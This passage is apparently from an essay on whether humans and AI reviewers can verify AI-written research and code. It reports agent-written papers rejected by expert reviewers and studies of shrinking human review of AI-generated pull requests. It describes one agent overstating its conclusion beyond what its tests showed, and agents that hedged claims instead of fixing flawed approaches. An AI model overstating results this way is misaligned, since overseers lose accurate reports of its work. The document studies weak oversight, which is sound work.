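Most research has no formal proof, but others can often repeat the calculations. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps without supervision) could answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

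The authors rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, and their code could reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that didn't follow from the results. One agent tested a few possible signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. Rerunning its code would confirm that those signals failed, but not that no others would work.

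These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues chose them because ordinary conference reviewers often lack the expertise to judge such papers. The result is therefore good evidence that people can judge work they have already done themselves, which is not what claim 1 requires. It is weak evidence about whether someone who had never worked on the questions would have noticed the same faults. The reviewers also knew that AI agents had written the papers, and may have favored their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but two research questions are a very small sample.

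The agents also asked AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues think this points to a gap between generating and verifying research, which developers might use for training. But they acknowledge they couldn't establish how accurate the AI reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Measuring accuracy would also require testing whether the AI approves good papers.

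Good criticism wasn't enough to improve the papers either. When reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again with a better approach. But the agents weren't trained on the reviews, so the experiment doesn't test claim 2.

### Software and delayed consequences

Programs are easier to evaluate than research when their defects are visible. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly check whether it works. A user can see that photographs load, but not whether strangers can read her private messages or whether the next engineer will understand the code, so software companies usually have a second developer review each proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the product.

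*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this process at a company that wanted to double its developers' output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

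| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed at least as much code overall. If 3.1 times as many pull requests arrived and the share with written comments fell from 39% to 21%, the number with written comments rose by about two-thirds and the number without them roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers can fall behind once a machine writes the code, even if judging a change is much faster than writing it.

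Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The findings are consistent with missed flaws being rare, but also with Wentworth's view that they are common and nobody has noticed them yet. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may have had a different experience.

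Less complete data from open-source projects also suggests that much AI-written code gets no formal review from people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests by AI agents in popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without commenting. AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in projects that develop AI typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it.

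Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing numbers of pull requests lead developers to adopt AI for reviewing. In its survey, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Checking comments is easier than searching for every flaw, but it doesn't reveal the flaws the AI missed.

A program is also harder to judge when its flaws take time to cause trouble. If a change breaks a website immediately, users complain and developers can undo it the same day. But a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and confusing code may cause no trouble until another developer has to change it. If an evaluator approves such a program, no one may notice her mistake until after developers have trained the next model on her approval.
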